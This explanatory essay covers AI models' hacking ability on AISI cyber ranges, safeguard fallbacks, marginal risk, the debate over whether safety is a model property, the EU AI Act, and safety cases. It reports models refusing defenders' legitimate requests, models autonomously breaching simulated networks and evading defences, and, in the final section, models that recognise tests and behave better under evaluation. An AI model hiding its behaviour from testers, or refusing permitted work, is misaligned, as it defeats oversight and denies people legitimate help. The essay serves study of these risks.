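Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Fable is the version for the general public. Anthropic's card for the two often uses the names interchangeably because Anthropic ran many of the tests without those safeguards. But it ran the prompt injection tests on Fable with Fable's usual fallback, in which a classifier can block a request and pass it to Opus 4.8, an older model. Some of the behaviour tested as Fable 5.1 could therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

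One table on election-related requests has a score from Fable 5.1 in the row for Mythos 5.1, because Mythos wasn't generally available on Anthropic's chat website. Anthropic explains this in a note below the table, but a reader who copies only the row would attribute the score to the wrong product.

When Anthropic tested Opus 5 together with its fallback to Opus 4.8, the combination scored slightly worse on some measures of good behaviour than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 behaved less well. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing serious damage. Someone asking how "Opus 5" behaves could reasonably mean the model alone or the combination.

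The arrangement continues in the latest versions, released in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 passes blocked requests about hacking to Opus 4.8 and blocked requests about biology to Opus 5. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so users get answers from the older models less often. A tester who attacks Fable 5.2 with requests that look like hacking may partly be measuring Opus 4.8, while a customer who uses Fable 5.2 only for bookkeeping may never get an answer from Opus 4.8.

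## Testing an AI model's hacking ability on networks without defenders

An attacker can plant a prompt injection to turn someone else's agent against its user. He could also have his own agent break into a network, so governments and developers test how well models can hack. Calling a model dangerous is as incomplete as calling a mechanism secure, because it leaves out whose network the model attacks and who is guarding it.

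The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone.

### The April test of Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI first gave it short puzzles that require exploiting a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete a year earlier. However, each puzzle tests a single skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

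AISI therefore used a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so AISI expected better results with a higher limit.

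Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. In a real company, an analyst might notice the intruder at step 5 and disconnect the machine. The model also started with access to the network, and AISI knew that a route existed because it had put the vulnerabilities there.

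AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had gained access to the network. It declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The model's three successes show that a network like The Last Ones isn't safe from it. But because nobody defends The Last Ones, even more successes there wouldn't show how the model would perform against active defenders.

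AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

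The two versions had the same public name. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic gave the stronger version to selected organisations on 7 April, while some early tests used a weaker internal version. AISI's first results therefore seem to have understated the hacking ability of the model those organisations already had.

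### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it.

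Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range's defences, which include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity). The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI did not deliberately build an attack route into it.

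The models had a connection to the network but no login. Their task was to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account for the company's research systems. They worked out how to do this themselves by testing hypotheses about the defences and building their own tools.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and a technical fault cut its twelfth run short. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, although it nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Sol's score on an undefended network therefore did not predict that it would always fail on a hardened one.

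Nobody watched the alerts in Zero Energy, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. The models therefore started in what AISI called a position of "assumed compromise", as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and another inside it.

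Other omissions probably made the attack harder. The network had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines, both of which help real intruders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said this network may be more secure than many real company networks. He also warned that the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

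### When somebody fights back

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, tested AI attackers on simulated networks with and without defenders. Without defenders, the attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time across the networks. The paper then added an AI defender running Claude Opus 4.6. In a military scenario, the attacker failed to take control of any of the 15 machines in 48 minutes. In a company scenario, the same defender didn't stop the attack, but the attacker needed three times as long and took control of 45% fewer machines.

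A smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers did as well as Opus 4.6 in the military scenario. In the company scenario, it noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, ten times faster than Opus 4.6. The researchers found that monitoring was the critical factor, because defenders can't respond to an intrusion they don't see.

In another study, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), AI attackers could alter their malicious code to get past a machine's defences. However, their results varied a lot from run to run, and they left warning signs when the network had defences.

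Both studies predate the Astra models. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but never succeeded against "fully hardened" ones. That seems to conflict with AISI's results on a network it also called hardened. The two organisations most likely used the word for different defences, which is a good reason to list the defences rather than call a network hardened.

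Irregular also measured evasion, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52% compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the improvement that got Astra through Zero Energy may not have made it much better at hiding, which could be the most important skill against an alert security team.

The length of an attack also affects whether defenders notice it in time. A team that watches its network day and night would have 15 hours to notice a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra. But if a company reads its alerts only on weekdays, and that run starts at six on a Friday evening, the attacker would have the password by half past nine on Saturday morning. The fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have finished before midnight on Friday.

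### How much a model adds

Even a model that can break into real networks may not cause much new harm, because criminals already break into networks without it. Marginal risk is the harm that a model adds beyond what attackers could do anyway:

$$\text{marginal harm} = \text{harm with the model} - \text{harm without it}$$

The second term includes everything else attackers could use, such as their own skills, ordinary hacking tools and other AI models, so the answer depends on the attacker. A government's hacking unit may gain little from a model that can do what its staff already do, but a petty criminal who can't program may gain a lot.

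AISI's ranges don't directly measure marginal risk. They show what a model can do alone, and Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. To estimate it, a tester would have to compare how similar people perform with and without the model, or at least compare the model with models already available.

Epoch AI made the second kind of comparison in June, using all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview. It distinguished between finding a software flaw and developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

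The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected organisations to check their own software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of flaws rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them.

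Some evidence suggests that they would have. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a better test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

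A model can add risk even if it can do only what skilled criminals already do. Suppose a gang can take over two weakly defended networks a week by hand and no well-defended ones. With a model, it takes over 40 weakly defended networks a week and still no well-defended ones. A test on a well-defended network would find no difference, even though the gang now has 38 more victims a week. As Murray observed about van Eck's screens, attackers choose a method because it is cheap. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

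Marginal risk can also mislead when several developers use it. Each may correctly say that its new model adds little risk beyond that of the models its rivals have already released, but after ten such releases the total increase may be large.

### Who gets the model

A developer can reduce the danger without changing the model, by deciding who may use it and when. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to major technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes this programme, Project Glasswing, as an attempt to secure important software before others get comparable tools.

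Project Glasswing affects two of the blanks in the security claim defined at the start. It delays when ordinary criminals with such a model join the class of attackers, and it removes flaws from the software those criminals will later attack.

Only people who install the fixes get the second benefit. Once a vendor publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong, and Mythos Preview could write exploits for known flaws by itself. Anthropic therefore warned organisations to install security updates much faster. Publishing many fixes at once may leave a clinic that installs them every three months less safe, even though it protects a company that installs them the same day.

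In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Far more people gained access, but they couldn't use all of the model's abilities. OpenAI took a similar approach. It delayed Astra in August because the model had reached what OpenAI considered critical hacking ability, and a few days later it gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Models had been refusing many of defenders' legitimate requests, since a request to write an exploit can look the same whether it comes from an attacker or from someone testing their own system.

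AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, so the Zero Energy results don't show what a member of the public can do with the models. The results still help decide how strong the safeguards need to be, since an attacker who bypasses them gets something close to the model that AISI tested.

Selective access also leaves people out. About 2,000 approved organisations use OpenAI's programme for defenders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Public bodies and water systems are among the least likely to employ a full-time security analyst, and the company has started a pilot for them in more than 40 American states. Organisations with access can find weaknesses before an attacker does. In two weeks of such work on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI found and fixed several real problems.

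This head start is temporary. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open model tested. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the latest jumps in closed models' abilities as quickly. Haigh still expects open models with hacking skills like Astra's to appear during 2027.

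### Whether the caveats breed complacency

A manager may decide that a test without defenders doesn't apply to his company. Coverage of AISI's April results shows how easily this can happen. AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, but Help Net Security reported that AISI had found that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI hadn't tested the model on a hardened network, so Help Net Security had presented an open question as a reassuring finding.

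The lack of defenders made the April test less realistic only for organisations that have defenders. A small firm with old software and nobody to read its alerts has a network more like The Last Ones than like a bank's, so for that firm the lack of defenders made the test more realistic. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

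A caveat can also go out of date. AISI's statement about well-defended systems was accurate in April, but less than eight months later two models had broken into a network with many of the defences that the earlier ranges lacked. Even AISI, which had built that network, expected it to hold for longer. AISI measures progress partly by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded that trend.

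*The AI security landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that the latest models follow long-term trends rather than marking a sudden change. Its example is a software engineering test, which is weaker evidence about hacking than Epoch AI's index. Even if the Forum is right, the trend is steep enough that a poorly defended company still has reason to worry, and the company could have seen the danger coming.

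There are also signs of real harm. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase could be because victims are now more likely to suspect AI, and "AI-assisted" may mean anything from a better-written email to a fully automated break-in. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was "AI-enabled". CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some of the department's services were still offline a week later. Without knowing what the AI did, nobody can tell whether the attackers would have succeeded anyway.

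Complacency is therefore a danger, but so is leaving out the caveats. A company that believes a model can defeat any defence has little reason to pay for a security team, even though the tests with defenders suggest that monitoring helps. It seems better to state what a test left out, which organisations also lack it, and when the test took place. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also tells them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, which a clinic with one part-time technician can't do. But the technician can disconnect machines that don't need internet access, which protects them from remote attackers even on days when nobody is monitoring the network.

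## The dispute over whether safety is a property of an AI model

A clinic's technician can disconnect machines but can't change the AI models that attackers use. The models' developers can, but they have never seen the clinic's network. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers therefore can't make a model safe by themselves. They in effect applied Courtney's principle to AI, writing that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningless until someone specifies a context.

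### The argument from missing context

Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on facts outside it, such as who receives it and what comes with it.
2. The model can't see those facts, and a person who wants to misuse it can withhold them.
3. A model that has to decide alone will therefore refuse harmless requests, grant harmful ones, or both.
4. So the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, especially where attackers use its outputs.

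Their first example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. An honest email from a colleague could use the same words. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model doesn't receive, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

Even a model that never wrote anything false could aid disinformation by summarising true news stories for someone who then adds a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

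For phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email. They also favour monitoring by whoever runs the model. An analyst reviewing an account can look at hundreds of requests together and may already know about an attack that followed, whereas the model has to judge each request as it arrives.

The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies to many accidents, biases and prompt injections, though less strongly. Within misuse, they make exceptions for sexual images of children and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The second exception is weaker because the person asking for a passage may own the copyright.

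They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person depicted consented. They then accepted that such images illustrate their rule, but added that refusing to produce any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, unlike refusing to write any emails.

### Refusing without knowing who is asking

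That correction exposes a gap between the third step and the fourth. A developer can sensibly refuse a whole category of requests without knowing which of them are malicious. Suppose a share *p* of the requests are malicious, refusing one of these prevents harm worth *H*, and an honest request is worth *B* to the person who makes it. Refusing them all is better if

$$pH > (1-p)B$$

Suppose one in 100 requests for a business email is malicious and does £50 of harm, and an honest email is worth £1. Refusing would prevent an average of 50p of harm per request and lose 99p of benefit, so the model should write the emails. Now suppose only one in 10,000 requests for help with making a virus more contagious is malicious, but refusing that one prevents £1 billion of harm. If honest requests are worth £1,000 each, refusing prevents an average of £100,000 of harm per request and loses about £1,000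 of benefit, so the model should refuse.

The second answer would change if *H* were below about £10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably expect a low *H*, because they argue that information about pathogens is easy to find online and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. *H* reflects marginal risk, so it depends on what else attackers have. The developer needs facts about the world to make the decision, but can still implement it in the model.

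In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, while other measures belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thought blanket statements that exclude either approach were unhelpful.

O'Keefe's title contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's, but the two claims mostly answer different questions, since one is about where harm is determined and the other is about where it is best prevented. A car factory is the best place to fit seat belts, even though the injuries in a crash depend on the road, the speed and the other car. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better answer to the first question, and O'Keefe is right that it doesn't settle the second. They agree with him that work on models is useful, and they mention the principle of the "least cost avoider", which puts the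 duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. They still disagree with him about how much of the safety work should be done on models, and the right share may be different for phishing and for pathogens.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many criticisms of rules centred on AI models compelling, and recommends mapping the whole system before choosing where to intervene. It warns against spending everything on the component that visibly failed, and gives Hurricane Katrina as an example. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system after the hurricane, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

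Developers can also give the system some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that only verified users should get answers that could help either a researcher or an attacker. This splits one group of people in the formula into two with very different values of *p*. The proposal is only an outline, and a verified researcher can still be malicious or lose a password.

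The second step of the argument has also weakened since 2024. In Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the model writes one email and has no access to the attachment. When an agent does the whole job, from studying the victim to building the fake login page, its context includes much more of what makes the job malicious. An attacker can divide the work into innocent-looking pieces and give each to a separate session, but then has to plan and assemble the attack himself.

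### A capability that is dangerous in almost any hands

If a model could guide an untrained person through every step of making a pandemic virus, it seems pedantic to ask about its context before calling it dangerous.

The danger still depends on context, but the context hardly varies between public products. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) examine a similar capability, which would significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. They point out that harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and the necessary resources. The same model might do no harm on an isolated computer that only a few trusted scientists can use. But once a developer offers it to the public, some users will be hostile, whatever product it is in. Calling the model "dangerous" is then shorthand for a claim about almost every public setting, much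 as calling MD5 "broken" is shorthand for a claim about collisions.

Prevention should start with the model and with access to it. Laboratories that sell DNA can check their orders, and governments can prepare for epidemics, but these defences have to work against every user everywhere. Withholding the capability once is easier, though the other defences are still needed in case that fails.

### A model that anyone can download

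When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), nobody can list in advance all the environments where the model will run. In the security claim defined at the start, A becomes everyone who can get a copy, and E becomes every computer that can run it. The developer can't monitor those computers, suspend a user or recall the copies.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that open and closed release might not differ much in safety if defences have to be outside the model. They acknowledged that closed models are easier to monitor, and wanted a separate comparison for each kind of misuse. Under a framework they had worked on, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a substantial risk for intimate images made without consent. The finding about software flaws predates models that can take over a simulated company network by themselves, so the comparison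 would have to be repeated today.

Publishing the weights also changes which safeguards a developer can rely on. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, training a model to refuse and filtering its inputs are plausible protections only if people use the model through an interface the developer monitors. A user with the weights can switch off the filter and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer's remaining option is to change what the model can do before releasing it.

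EleutherAI's researchers and their partners removed material related to biological threats from a model's training data. Christ Church, Oxford, reports that the resulting model resisted retraining on up to 25,000 papers about topics such as virology and bioweapons, and that the method was over ten times more effective than earlier ones. This result covers only attackers who retrain the model on no more than 25,000 papers. A model that never learned virology may still be able to use a virology paper that someone gives it.

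Anthropic has tried a more flexible method, called GRAM, which trains a model so that knowledge of virology, hacking, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language each goes into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as never training on that subject, without making the model worse overall. For an attacker retraining the model on a small amount of harmful data, restoring the ability was about as hard as in a model trained on filtered data. A developer could use this method to publish a version without virology and give the full version to approved laboratories, so the choice of version would depend on the user even though the change is inside the model.

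### A model with aims of its own

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies least well to a model that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. In misuse, a person hides the context from the model, but a model with an unintended goal can do harm without anyone hiding context from it, and better information could make it more dangerous. Every product that uses the model has the same tendency, and a customer who only rents access can't train it away.

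*AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the permissions, infrastructure and oversight around it. A tendency toward the first kind of failure can reasonably be described as a property of the model, but the harm it causes depends on the product. A model with no tools can only try to influence the people who read its answers, whereas the same model might delete a company's records if it has access to them.

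The developer is best placed to correct such a tendency, because the correction would protect every customer. No method can yet guarantee that the correction has worked, so customers also have reason to limit the model's permissions. A model with hidden aims might behave well whenever it recognises a test, which makes this the hardest of these cases to evaluate.

### How the EU AI Act uses both views

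The European Union's AI Act bases some duties on what a system is for and applies others to general-purpose models regardless of how customers use them.

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. A shop that uses a language model to write advertisements does not have a high-risk system, but a shop that uses the same model to rank job applicants probably does. The Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, which is close to Courtney's application and environment.

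According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, the party with the heaviest legal obligations. This also applies to general-purpose systems, so the shop can't leave those obligations with the company that sold it a chatbot.

Classifying a system by its purpose still leaves out much of its environment. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, notes that the Act gives a multinational with its own lawyers and auditors the same risk classification as a small recruitment firm with little capacity for oversight. He is right that the high-risk rules hardly address whether an organisation is able to use a system responsibly. But his claim that the Act focuses mainly on models goes too far, because those rules depend on the system's purpose and impose duties on the organisations that use it.

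Chapter V of the EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 51 adds a category of models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations). Under Article 55, providers of these models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

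Narayanan and Kapoor complained that policymakers had chosen a threshold of 10²⁶ operations rather arbitrarily, and the threshold in the EU AI Act is ten times lower. Neither threshold measures danger, since a small model trained on virology could be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. But a developer knows how much computing it has used before it has any customers, and testing a model once is cheaper than having thousands of customers repeat the same tests. Chapter V of the Act is therefore easier to defend as a practical decision to prevent harm at the model level than as a claim that the model is the source of the harm.

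A similar threshold determines when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts it at a third of the original training compute, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model trained with 10²⁵. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of this, so someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model would not normally become its provider under this test.

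In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The other dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on particular practices, such as social scoring (Article 5) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models (Chapter V) |
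| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine providers of those models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material (Article 5) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the purposes in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

In December 2026, the duties attached to models are in force, but most of those attached to high-risk purposes have been postponed. The postponed rules include Article 25, so a shop that turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool doesn't yet become the tool's provider.

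The new bans combine both views. A company may not offer a system intended to make the forbidden images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably makes them. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, as well as adding filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection around the model. A company whose system is meant for making intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent, which Narayanan and Kapoor said couldn't be determined by a model. Even their clearest exception depends slightly on context, because the European Union lets authorities generate child abuse material for criminal proceedings where national law allows it, and lets testers generate it to check that a system complies.

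### What a test of a model alone can support

Engineers in dangerous industries have long had to state the context in which a system is safe. In 1965, after the Windscale fire, the British nuclear industry began using safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. Habli and colleagues quote a British defence standard that requires a safety case to show that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". This wording closely resembles Courtney's sentence about security.

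A test of a model alone can support narrower claims. If a model takes over a simulated network, it is at least that capable with those tools. If it gives virology advice whenever someone asks, any protection must come from outside the model. Testers can also compare two models under the same conditions, although the ranking may change in another product.

Showing that customers' data is safe requires testing the deployed system, with its tools, permissions, filters, users and monitoring. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that nobody can assess a model's safety separately from its prompts, connected documents, tools and working routines, because these strongly shape what it does.

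Even specialists sometimes don't make clear what system and use a safety claim covers. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The difference matters because a model that can't scheme without long-term memory might be able to once somebody adds it. The case covered "internal deployment", but it didn't fully describe which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose oversight.

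### Models that recognise tests

Testing the complete system doesn't help much if the model behaves differently during the test. A cash machine keeps a card after three wrong PINs whether or not an engineer is watching, but a language model can change its behavior when a task looks artificial.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of 413 test sessions from records of 333 real ones. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test session as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several versions old, scored highest.

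Joe Needham (not the Needham of the 1978 protocols) and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025, in which the best model scored 0.83. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), that was still below a simple human baseline. Li and colleagues' score isn't directly comparable with this one, because they used different sessions and chose the most effective questions for each model.

A model may be able to recognise a test but not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore consider their scores an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided the models answered honestly. Some models do mention being tested without being asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of one set of scheming tests, and the share of Anthropic's tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator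 that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Recognition would be harmless if it didn't affect behaviour, but several groups of researchers have changed the internal signals associated with it and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed too. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share *d* of the tasks it considers real, and never in those it considers tests. It recognises a share *r* of tests, and mistakes a share *f* of real tasks for tests. Then

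$$\text{harm rate in tests} = (1-r)\,d, \qquad \text{harm rate in use} = (1-f)\,d$$

If *d* is 1%, *r* is 90% and *f* is 20%, the rate in tests is 0.1% but the rate in use is 0.8%, eight times as high. The two rates are the same if *r* equals *f*. If the model recognises every test, the rate in tests is zero, however large *d* is.

A model might also behave worse in a simulation than in real use, because nothing there has consequences, and it might deliberately do badly in a test of ability. Success in such a test is more reliable evidence than failure, because a model can't fake taking over a network, though testers still have to check that it didn't exploit a flaw in the test. The possibility that a model may behave differently when tested most weakens clean results on tests of good behaviour, which a developer would most like to cite before a release.

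Li and colleagues recommend publishing, with each result, how easily models recognise the test. Testers can also make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation and having the model being tested rewrite the last replies. This only partly solves the problem. Even after models had rewritten the last nine messages, how much a conversation seemed like a test still depended on which model had originally written it.

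The remaining option is to monitor real use, where there is no test for the model to detect. But if a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a company would have to observe about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. By then the harm would have occurred, so the company also needs to restrict the model's permissions enough that the company could survive the first failure.
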